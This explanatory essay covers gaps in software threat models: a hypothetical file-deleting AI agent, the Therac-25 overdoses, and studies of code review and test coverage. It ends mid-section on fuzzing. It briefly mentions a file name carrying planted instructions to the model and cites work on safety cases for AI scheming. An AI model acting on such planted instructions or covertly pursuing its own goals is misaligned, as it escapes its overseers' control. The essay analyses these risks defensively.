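# Completeness of threat models in software safety: what code review and testing leave out

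## What code review, testing and threat models each establish

Software developers usually check a program in two ways before they release it. In code review, someone other than the author reads the code and looks for mistakes. In testing, developers run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the ones they want. Both methods compare the program with an account of what it must do and what it must never do. The part of that account that deals with harm is the threat model, which states what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and what the developers assume will not happen. The term comes from computer security, where it refers to attackers, but in a wider sense it also covers accidents.

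Code review and testing can give good evidence that a program avoids the harms listed in its threat model. They give much less evidence about how completely the threat model covers the kinds of harm the system can cause. A program can therefore pass every check and still cause a kind of harm that the threat model omits.

### From harms to requirements to tests

A harm category is a kind of bad outcome, such as a radiation overdose or damage to another company's systems, rather than a single instance of one. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a control problem, uses the term "losses" and has stakeholders identify them before the analysis begins. The next step is to identify hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm when outside conditions are unfavourable. A nuclear plant that releases radioactive material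 is in a hazardous state whether or not the wind is blowing towards a city, and engineers can do something about the release but not the wind.

Negating a hazard gives a requirement. In the handbook's aviation example, one loss is death or injury, the hazard is that aircraft come closer together than the minimum separation, and the requirement is that they keep at least that separation. The written requirements together form the specification. A test can then put two simulated aircraft on converging courses and check whether the distance between them ever falls below the minimum. A reviewer can look for the code that enforces the same requirement.

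Every test also needs a rule, called the test oracle, that decides whether the result is a pass or a failure. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function correctly answers "no" for 1900, but only a tester who knows the exception for century years can tell that the answer is right. Ideally, that knowledge comes from the specification. An oracle derived from the existing code accepts whatever the code already does, so it catches later changes but misses faults that were there from the start. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve large language models, and just over half used no specification.

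The chain runs from harms to hazards, then to requirements, then to tests and review questions. Engineers often record it in a table so that they can trace any test back to the harm behind it. Gaps in the later columns, such as a requirement without a test, show up as empty cells. But a harm that nobody listed has no row, so it leaves no empty cell for an auditor to notice. NASA's software engineering handbook warns that gaps in the system-level hazard analysis cascade into the software analysis. *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process* (Turner, 2019) makes the same point about industrial risk management, where an unidentified hazard can bypass every later step, including safeguards.

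### A storage agent with 200 passing tests

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions with tools over many steps. Suppose a company builds one that goes through files in cloud storage, judges which ones nobody uses, and deletes them. The developers list four harms and work down the chain from each.

| Listed harm | Requirement | Test | Review question |
|---|---|---|---|
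| Loss of data in active use | Never delete a file that anyone has opened in the last 90 days | Offer a file opened yesterday; pass if it survives | Does the agent look up the last access before each deletion? |
| Loss of legal evidence | Never delete a file under legal hold | Offer an old file under legal hold; pass if it survives | Does the code read the hold marker? |
| Leak of private data | Never make a private file public | Run the agent on a private folder; pass if permissions stay the same | Can any command change permissions? |
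| Runaway cost | Never spend more than $50 in a run | Offer a million tiny files; pass if the agent stops in time | Does the limit sit outside the model's control? |

They write 50 tests for each of the four harms. All 200 pass and, according to the coverage tool, execute every line of the code. The reviewer has a satisfactory answer to all four questions.

In its first week, the agent finds a large folder that is not under legal hold and that nobody has opened for 400 days. The agent deletes it. The folder was a backup that another team kept in case its main database failed. Nobody had opened it because the database had not failed yet.

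No requirement mentions other teams' backups, so the agent met its specification. If the test environment had contained an old backup, the oracle would have scored its deletion as a pass, since clearing old files is the agent's job. Full line coverage did not reveal the fault, which was a missing check, because coverage measures only how much of the existing code the tests ran. A reviewer from the other team might well have objected, but from her own knowledge rather than from the list. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), a paper on automated testing, notes that one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. Here, the storage team and the owners of the backup would have disagreed about whether the deletion was correct.

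### What the 200 tests do show

Passing tests still give an upper bound on the program's failure rate. Suppose the program fails with probability p on each run. The chance that it passes n independent runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest failure rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, after n passes and no failures. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, this is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons who reported operations with no complications.

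For the storage agent, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5% (the exact formula gives 1.49%). If each test checks for only one of the four harms, the bound for any single harm is based on 50 tests and rises to about 6%. Both bounds are high for an agent that runs every day. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 runs would take 30,000 passing tests.

The arithmetic also depends on conditions that software tests often break. The trials have to be independent, and 50 small variations on one scenario are not. The tests have to be representative, so the storage accounts in them should resemble those the agent will work with, and a developer's invented folders may not. The failure rate has to stay constant, so the count of trials has to start again whenever the underlying model is updated.

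Even with all of that in order, the rule of three bounds only failures that the oracle can recognise. Let p be the probability that a run causes a certain harm, and d the probability that the oracle flags the harm when it happens. Developers observe failures in testing at a rate of p × d, and the rule bounds that product. For an unlisted harm, d is zero, so the product is zero whatever p is. If the agent deletes a backup that someone relies on in one run out of ten, it does so about 20 times in 200 test runs, but the oracle registers no failures and the bound is 1.5%. In 20,000 runs it does so about 2,000 times, and the bound falls to 0.015% although the rate of harm is still 10%.

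Medical researchers know this problem. A 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, quoted by Eypasch and colleagues, states the rule of three for "the event about which we are concerned", so the rule applies only once someone has a particular event in mind. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) tells reviewers to check how rigorously a trial's researchers looked for harm before trusting its figures, because trials that use checklists and active monitoring report substantially more side effects than trials that rely on patients' complaints.

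### Three ways a harm goes missing

The backup could have dropped out of the threat model by different routes, depending on what the storage team discussed and wrote down.

One reason a threat model can miss a loss is where the team drew the system boundary. The team may have defined its system as the agent and the storage account, and left out other teams' recovery plans. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device therefore disabled the company's cars on the local ferries. They could not drive off at the other end, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Nothing in the cars had failed, but the designers had not considered the ferry part of the system. The handbook advises engineers to draw the boundary around what they can control,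 which is sensible for hazards, but it adds that losses may lie beyond the boundary. A team that forgets this will miss those losses.

An assumption can also keep a harm out of a threat model. The team may have discussed backups and dropped the subject because company policy tells every team to label the data it wants to keep. In that case, the team knew about the harm but excluded it because of a false belief about the world. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, also in the handbook, shows how an assumption can cause a similar omission at the next stage, the requirements. The spacecraft's legs produced false landing signals as they unfolded. The software requirements did not mention these signals, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that moment. Engineers later decided to start it early, and it shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

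Or nobody thought of backups at all.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) draws nearly the same distinctions in NUREG-1855, its guidance on uncertainty in risk calculations for nuclear plants. Analysts may leave a class of events out of scope, omit something because they believe its contribution is negligible, or fail to recognise that it exists. If analysts knowingly left a risk out, they can set an upper limit on it by assuming the worst. They cannot do this for a risk that nobody has recognised, so the NRC relies on other methods there, such as safety margins. For the storage agent, a 30-day delay before any deletion becomes final would be such a margin, and it would protect the backup even if nobody had mentioned backups.

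A harm that the team listed but tested badly is easier to deal with than one it never listed. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system and compiler that an AI agent wrote, includes an example. The compiler mishandled a multiplication and so calculated the wrong positions in arrays. One test should have exposed this, but it kept passing because it wrote and read its arrays with the same wrong formula, and the two errors cancelled out. Everyone involved knew that arrays had to work. From that requirement, a tester could have worked out that a stronger test was needed, and such a test would have found the fault. With an unlisted harm, testers have no requirement to start from, and more tests of the listed harms do not help them find it.

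### Accidents and attackers

The harms a team thinks of depend partly on its profession. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), safety analysts try to stop a system from harming its environment, while security analysts try to stop the environment, often an adversary in it, from harming the system. Security analysts define harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

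A security analyst reviewing the storage agent would ask who could steal its credentials, or whether a stranger could plant a file whose name contains instructions to the model. STRIDE, a checklist of attack types, prompts questions like these. But the backup incident involved no attacker. The analyst might have found the problem under "availability", but only after listing the other team's data as an asset to protect. A safety analyst starts from the damage and works back to its causes, for instance with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could produce an accident. This approach is also limited here, because no component failed. Khlaaf stresses that safety engineers have to consider the harm a system does while it meets its specification, and she criticises AI developers for assuming that a system is safe if it does what they intended.

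Safety analysis tends to leave out intent. An analyst who treats failures as chance events can reasonably judge that three of them are very unlikely to coincide, but an attacker may cause all three at once. Khlaaf argues that a safety analysis can often include a threat model, since a threat can count as one type of hazard. This seems right for listing harms, but a team still needs people who think like attackers to list the causes.

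### Why nobody can certify that the list is complete

Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, reduces the problem to two questions: "Have you thought of everything?" and, if so, "how do you know?" In his view, common methods cannot answer them, including HAZOP, in which a team considers what would happen if each property of a design went beyond its intended range. In Ladkin's own method, analysts first list all the objects in a description of the system, their properties and the relations between them. They then go through every hazard that can be expressed in these terms. If they do this rigorously, their list of hazards is complete relative to the description.

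For the storage agent, the description might contain files, owners, dates of last access, permissions and legal holds. Analysts could use it to express "the agent deletes a file that its owner opened yesterday", but not "the agent deletes a file that another team relies on", because "relies on" is not among the relations. Adding that relation would expose the hazard, but the analysts must already have thought of reliance to add it, and nothing in the enlarged description shows that no other relation is missing. To establish that, they would need a still wider description for comparison, which could itself be incomplete. Any procedure that finishes uses a finite description, whereas the ways in which people can come to depend on a stored file have no fixed limit, and new ones appear after release. A finite procedure can therefore certify that a list of harms is complete against a stated description,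 but not that an open-ended list is complete.

Ladkin (2016) thinks people give up on completeness too early. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, part of a 2016 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, he found it odd to call completeness impossible when a team can state a criterion, show that it has met the criterion, and then consider what the criterion leaves out. Drew Rae, another participant, objected that this works only if someone maintains a complete and accurate causal model of the system. Ladkin replied that, to his knowledge, neither of his two critics had ever tried the method. That reply does little to answer Rae's objection for a system like the storage agent, whose surroundings change every week. Ladkin's method does at least replace a general worry with a specific question about what the description omits.

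Analysts can measure the risk outside the list only in hindsight. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reexamines the Space Shuttle's record. Before the 25th flight, which ended in the Challenger disaster, the risk of losing the crew was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have predicted. For nuclear power, the paper compares three core meltdowns in about 15,000 reactor-years with an early official prediction of one in 20,000, a ratio of four. Two of the three meltdowns involved causes that the prediction had left out: inadequate control-room instruments at Three Mile Island and operators' wrong actions at Chernobyl. The nuclear estimate is rough because it rests on only three accidents. Both ratios also include risks that analysts had listed but underrated, so the share due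 to incomplete lists alone must be smaller.

With AI systems, it is difficult even to attempt a full list of hazards. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that the traditional engineering practice of enumerating all hazards before operation is infeasible for these systems, because new capabilities and risks are discovered only under realistic testing. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which covers AI systems that might covertly pursue their own goals, acknowledges that "there is no agreed upon procedure to ensure completeness of threat modeling". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers a modest remedy in its checklist, which has developers add an explicit "completeness claim" wherever their safety argument assumes they have identified all the relevant cases. For the storage agent, the claim would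 be that the four harms in the table are the only ones that matter, and the team with the backup could have read it and disagreed.

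## The Therac-25 radiation machine: a safety analysis that left out the software

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had a commercial version ready in late 1982, and eleven hospitals in the United States and Canada installed one. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. Three of them died from the overdose or its complications.

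AECL analysed the machine's safety in 1983. Its analysts considered the possibility that the machine would deliver the wrong beam, but they excluded programming errors as a cause because they assumed that testing had already dealt with them. Leveson and Turner (1993) give the fullest account of the case in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. They worked mainly from lawsuits and regulators' files because they could not obtain AECL's records of how it developed the software.

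### Software in place of interlocks

The machine accelerated electrons into a beam and used it in two ways. For tumours near the surface, it treated the patient with the electrons directly, and magnets spread the beam by sweeping it from side to side. For deeper tumours, it produced X-rays by firing a beam with about 100 times the current at a target. A cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their strength. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. The turntable also had a third position, with a mirror and a light that helped staff aim the machine, in which the beam was supposed to stay off.

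The main danger was that the beam would fire at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, leaving nothing to spread or weaken it. Manufacturers traditionally guarded against this with interlocks, devices that keep the beam off unless the equipment is in place. AECL's earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, had hardware interlocks and could run without their computers, which only added convenience. On the Therac-25, AECL used the computer for much of the positioning and checking of the turntable, and left out some of the old hardware protection. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 code and borrowing routines from the Therac-20.

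### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The estimates below are rough because the dose varied greatly when clinics later simulated the faults.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated overdose (rads) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Never established |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Never established; possibly the counter fault |
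| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure; less than in 1987 | Never established |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Editing fault |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Editing fault |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Counter fault |

After the first accident, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers said it could not. After the second accident, they could not reproduce the malfunction but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. They redesigned that part and told hospitals the change had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima developed striped burns a few months later, the staff ruled out an overdose, partly because of that figure.

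The dose display, the nearest thing the machine had to a test oracle, also misled operators during overdoses. An intense, unspread beam overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading. In the first Tyler accident, the screen showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested, along with the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired at the patient again.

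### How a fault tree works

AECL's 1983 analysis was a fault tree. To build one, an analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works backwards to the faults that could cause it. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines the two basic connections between events, called gates. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

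The analyst calculates the output probability of an OR gate with two independent inputs by adding the input probabilities and subtracting their product, which is negligible when both probabilities are small. For an AND gate with independent inputs, the analyst multiplies the input probabilities.

In an invented example, the top event is "the beam comes on with the turntable in the wrong position". The turntable is in the wrong position if its motor stops short (1 treatment in 1,000) or a worn latch lets it slip (2 in 1,000). The OR gate adds these probabilities, giving about 0.003. The beam comes on in that position only if a separate interlock also fails, which happens 1 time in 1,000. The AND gate multiplies 0.003 by 0.001, giving about 3 in a million.

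Now suppose that a program replaces the interlock and also moves the turntable. An error in the program sends the turntable to the wrong position in 1 treatment in 1,000, and half the time the same error disables the check. This adds a branch with a probability of 0.001 × 0.5, or 500 in a million, so the true risk is nearly 170 times the original result. An analyst who leaves out this branch still gets 3 in a million, even with correct arithmetic. Multiplying the chances of a wrong move and a failed check as if they were independent would also give the wrong probability for the branch, because one error can cause both.

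NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns that a fault tree is not exhaustive and includes only the faults the analyst considers realistic. Readers may not notice the gaps. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports experiments in which people judging such trees were "quite insensitive to what had been left out".

### What AECL's analysts assumed

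The report on the 1983 analysis listed three assumptions about the computer. The first was that extensive testing, on a simulator and on machines in the field, had reduced programming errors, and the analysis excluded any that remained. The second was that software does not wear out, which is true but irrelevant to errors present from the start. The third was that errors in running the program came from faulty hardware or random disturbances, such as electromagnetic noise.

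The tree did contain boxes for the computer, but the computer had practically no effect on the result. "Computer selects wrong energy" had a probability of 10⁻¹¹, and "Computer selects wrong mode" had a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number in the report, and they conclude from the listed assumptions that both boxes covered hardware failures only. The first box sat under an OR gate, where such a small probability adds almost nothing to the total.

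Testing could not have supported such figures. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when questioned, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even without a failure in that time, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about one in 900 hours. If 10⁻¹¹ was a rate per hour, supporting it would have taken 300 billion hours without a failure, or about 34 million years.

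NASA now tells analysts to treat a result of 10⁻⁹ or lower for a top event as "fictitious" and a sign that they have missed more likely causes. AECL's figures were for events lower in the tree, but they deserve the same suspicion. After the accidents, AECL commissioned a new safety analysis that gave every software event a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is ten million times the earlier figure for selecting the wrong energy, if the earlier figure was also hourly. Leveson and Turner thought the new number was also hard to justify, and compared it to using a single rate for every kind of failure in a car.

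### The editing fault

Several parts of the Therac-25's software ran at the same time and exchanged information through shared variables. The result could therefore depend on which part acted first, a kind of fault that programmers call a race condition. Both Tyler accidents happened in this way:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and moved the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard routine recorded that data entry was complete.
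2. The data-entry routine loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets. This took about eight seconds, with a separate delay for each magnet.
3. During each delay, the program was meant to watch for changes to the prescription. It did so only while a certain flag was on, and it switched the flag off at the end of the first delay.
4. The operator noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line before the eight seconds were over. The screen showed the correction, and another routine moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
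5. Once the magnets were ready, the data-entry routine saw that data entry was complete and handed over to the next stage. It never loaded the settings for electrons.

The beam was then set for X-rays while the turntable was positioned for electrons, and no part of the program compared the two. The program recorded data entry as complete once the cursor had reached the command line, even if it had since moved away. AECL's repair kept the magnet flag on until all the magnets were set, and added a variable that showed whether the cursor was still on the command line.

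A tester typing at an ordinary pace would probably have missed this fault, because it depended on a quick correction. Such speed came naturally to an operator who had entered hundreds of prescriptions. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident there. AECL's engineers then ran it for a day without reproducing the malfunction. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could trigger it, and he needed practice to type fast enough. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the fault either until Hager told him that the typing had to be fast.

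### The counter that returned to zero

The second Yakima accident involved a different fault. Before treatment, a setup routine ran repeatedly while it waited for the rest of the machine to be ready. On each pass it added one to a variable called Class3. Another routine checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero.

Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold the numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 reset it to zero, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. The setup routine could run several hundred times before a single treatment.

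In January 1987, the operator moved the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned it to the treatment position, while Class3 was zero. The program did not detect that the turntable was still in the mirror position, and it turned on the full beam. AECL repaired the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on every pass.

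A command given at a random moment coincides with the zero about once in 256 attempts. A tester would have to give the command about 770 times with the turntable in the mirror position to have a 95% chance of triggering the fault. Ordinary testing would hardly repeat one step that often. Edward Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whom Leveson and Turner quote, concluded that testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment. The machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without an accident.

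### Better testing or independent protection

AECL could have tested more thoroughly. Its quality assurance manager testified that the company did a "small amount" of software testing on a simulator and otherwise tested the machine as a whole. When the FDA asked for a test plan in 1986, AECL answered that no single plan existed. An FDA reviewer also noted an apparent lack of written software specifications.

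In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 textbook *Safeware*, Leveson calls the design "untestable", meaning that standard testing methods would most likely have missed the known errors. This seems too pessimistic about the Class3 counter. A programmer who tested that routine on its own could have set Class3 to 255 and seen the program skip the check on the next pass. Trying the largest value a variable can hold is an elementary test. The editing fault would have been much harder to find, because it appeared only when several routines ran together with particular timing.

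Her argument is stronger when applied to the whole machine. By February 1987, the FDA knew of two more defects besides the ones behind the Tyler and Yakima accidents. Pressing certain editing keys after typing the "beam on" command could start the beam, and the software replaced very low prescribed doses with a stored value without telling the operator. The causes of three of the six accidents were still unknown. Finding two or even four errors would not have shown that the software was safe enough to be the patient's only protection.

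The best evidence for independent protection comes from the Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped on the university's machine whenever a new class of students began to use it. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that some of their editing sequences triggered the same software error as in the Tyler accidents. But separate circuits on the Therac-20 kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

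AECL eventually added a circuit to the Therac-25, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive strength. The circuit worked whichever error had produced the pulse, so nobody had to identify the error first, as they would to repair the code. A sensor that checked only whether the turntable was in one of its two treatment positions would have protected patients less. It could have caught the Yakima fault but not the one at Tyler, where the turntable was in a treatment position that did not match the beam. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent position sensor in September 1985, and the Canadian regulator asked AECL for one that November, but AECL did not install it until after the last accident.

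The missing independent protection was therefore the deeper fault, although better testing might have prevented some of the injuries. Leveson and Turner likewise blame the individual coding errors less than poor engineering practice and a design that relied on software for safety. But independent protection also depends on the threat model. AECL could add a circuit to stop excessive pulses, whatever their cause, because everyone knew that too much radiation was harmful. Engineers cannot design such an interlock against a harm that nobody has listed.

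### Reused software and changed assumptions

The Therac-20 also shows how a good safety record can mislead a company that reuses software. Its editing error had caused no known injuries, but the software's safety depended on the machine's protective circuits. AECL reused some of the routines in the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits. The quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 code. This came to light only after the error behind the Tyler accidents was also found in the Therac-20's software.

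Leveson calls the Therac-25's software highly reliable because it worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. In her view, AECL mistook that reliability for safety. She later argued in *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular context, so developers cannot judge its safety by examining the software alone. A company that reuses code therefore needs to identify what the old system did for the software and check that the new one still does it.

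In the same article, she criticises the industry's reliance on risk calculations. In every accident involving software that she had investigated or read about over 30 years, someone had used such a calculation to persuade decision-makers that the accident could not happen. Her counterexample is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify and does not allow predicted probabilities. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy had lost about one submarine every three years. In the following 54 years, it lost none of the submarines in the programme. However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of banning probabilities from the effects of other changes in submarine design and operation.

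Leveson wrote in 2017 that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than from code that fails to meet them, yet most safety standards still concentrate on checking the code. The Therac-25 is an unusual example for this argument, because she and Turner had described it in 1993 as one of the few cases in which coding errors played a part. But a requirement was arguably missing too. If AECL had required the machine to compare the turntable's position with the beam settings immediately before every treatment, and to keep the beam off if they disagreed, a reviewer could have looked for that check without knowing that fast typing could cause a mismatch.

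## Experiments on what code reviewers and test suites miss

AECL relied on a single programmer and did little software testing, so the Therac-25 accidents are weak evidence about review and testing done well. Experiments give better evidence. Researchers typically take a program with known faults and count how many of them reviewers or test suites find. They can only count faults that someone has already identified, so these experiments cannot measure how often people overlook a harm nobody has thought of. But they can show how much detection depends on what reviewers have in mind when they start.

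### Asking reviewers to think about security

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, most of them software engineers, review the same 160 lines of Java code online. The code registered new users of a website, and the researchers had planted two security faults in it. If the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

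The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. They asked one group for an ordinary review and the other three to focus on security. Two of the security groups also received a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or a short one with seven questions that all applied to this code. Both checklists included questions that pointed to the two faults.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
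|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Eight of the 33 ordinary reviewers (24%) found at least one fault, compared with 84 of the 117 reviewers in the other groups (72%). The paper describes this difference as "eight times more likely", but eight is the ratio of the odds, and the share of reviewers who found a fault was three times as high in the other groups.

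The ordinary reviewers were roughly like a team whose threat model omits security. They knew security faults exist, but nothing in the task mentioned them. Several said afterwards that they had concentrated on other things, such as code structure. Three said finding the MD5 fault was not their responsibility, and one of these assumed someone else would assess security separately. The only ordinary reviewer who noticed the logged password worked for a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs.

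Adding either checklist made no detectable difference to what reviewers found, even though the checklists named the fault. Some reviewers did not know that MD5 was weak, so a question about weak methods could not help them, and a few read the checklist only after they had finished. However, the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Detection of the MD5 fault was seven percentage points higher with the short checklist, with a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Earlier experiments with checklists, which Braz and colleagues summarise, gave mixed results.

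Naming a category of harm therefore helped a great deal, but more than half of the reviewers looking for security faults still missed the logged password. Reviewers in everyday work might do worse, since 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment quit before the end, and those who finished were probably more motivated than average.

An experiment published in 2013 had a similar result with paid reviewers. The researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, all of well-known types. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

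### What reviewers of Chromium OS caught and missed

In a large project, the review tool usually shows reviewers the lines that the author added or removed rather than the whole system, so they have to know, or find out, how the rest of the program depends on those lines.

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared two groups of code reviews from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system: 516 in which someone caught a security fault and 374 in which reviewers approved a change containing one. They found the first group by searching 404,878 reviews for 105 words related to security and reading the results. They found the second by tracing later security fixes back to the changes that had introduced the faults. The table gives six of their 15 types of fault.

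| Type of fault | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource, such as memory | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parts that run at the same time | 109 | 13 |
| Failure to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |

These numbers are not detection rates, because the two groups came from separate searches and the number of undiscovered faults is unknown. The word search may also have favoured faults with standard names, such as "overflow". But the search terms also included "permission" and "privilege", and the search found only eight faults in access control.

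Reviewers did well when a few lines were enough to reveal the fault, such as a call to a dangerous function that they can recognise by name. It is harder to spot that a program uses memory after releasing it, because the release and the later use may be in different files, and the change may include only one of them. Paul and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to miss a fault when the change affected more directories. The number of directories was the strongest predictor in their statistical model. Reviewers who had often reviewed the same file before did better.

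Surprisingly, reviewers with a longer record of reviews across the whole project were slightly more likely to miss faults. The paper suggests that they may have been tired or rushed, or that ordinary reviewing does not teach people to recognise security faults. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Missing context is an even greater problem for the imaginary storage agent that deleted another team's backup. A reviewer who read all of the agent's code would still not have learned about the backup, because it was described in the other team's recovery plan.

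### How much test coverage reveals

Developers often judge a test suite by its coverage. Line coverage is the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of branches they execute, counting two branches for each point where the program chooses between two paths. Suppose the storage agent's code checks whether a file was last opened more than 90 days ago and, if so, deletes it. A test with a file last opened 400 days ago runs both the check and the deletion, so line coverage is 100%. Full branch coverage also requires a test in which the condition is false, such as one with a file opened yesterday.

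If the programmer wrote "90 days or more" by mistake, both tests would still pass and coverage would still be complete. Only a file last opened exactly 90 days ago would expose the error. Researchers make small changes like this on purpose to measure how good a test suite is. They call each altered program a mutant and score the suite by the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, applied this method to five large Java programs. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests, with 1,000 suites of each size, from three tests up to 3,000. They then ranked the suites by coverage and by mutants detected, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

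Across suites of all sizes, the correlation between line coverage and mutant detection was between 0.81 and 0.95. But larger suites have higher coverage and more chances to detect a mutant, so size alone could produce much of this relationship. When the researchers compared only suites of the same size, the correlation was usually low to moderate. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Branch coverage and an even stricter measure predicted detection no better than line coverage.

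*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), by Rahul Gopinath and colleagues, reached nearly the opposite conclusion at the same conference. It compared different projects instead of many suites for one project. Across 250 Java projects, test suites with higher line coverage detected clearly more mutants, and adding suite size did not improve the prediction of how many they detected.

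In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) tried to resolve the conflict. They argue that holding test suite size constant is a mistake. Developers add tests to exercise a feature or reach unexecuted code, rather than picking a fixed number at random, so size and coverage grow together. Holding one constant removes much of the variation in the other and necessarily weakens its correlation with fault detection.

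They also point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome have a ceiling. If 90% of suites detect a certain fault, even a perfect relationship gives a correlation of only about 0.58. This objection applies to later studies that looked at one real fault at a time, but not to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who scored each suite on thousands of mutants.

The criticism of holding suite size constant is convincing when the aim is to advise developers. Both sides agree that developers can use low coverage to find where to add tests. But high coverage does not necessarily make a suite good, because a test can execute a faulty line without checking its result.

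Neither side's results apply to harms missing from the specification, because a mutant can only remove a check that the developers thought to write. Inozemtseva and Holmes also had to assume that a mutant was harmless if the developers' full set of tests did not detect it, because inspecting each one by hand would have taken too long. Their measure of effectiveness therefore excluded all undetected mutants, which made up 35% of the mutants in one program.

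### Fuzzing and generic oracles

Fuzzing appears to avoid the need for a list. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and reports those that make it crash or hang. A common type starts with a few valid files, randomly changes parts of them and runs the program on each altered file. If a file makes the program execute new code, the fuzzer keeps that file and alters it further, so coverage guides the search rather than serving as a grade. Nobody has to predict that a photo with a negative width will crash an image viewer, because the fuzzer may produce such a photo by chance. Paul and colleagues recommend fuzzing to find unchecked input, a flaw that Chromium OS reviewers often missed.

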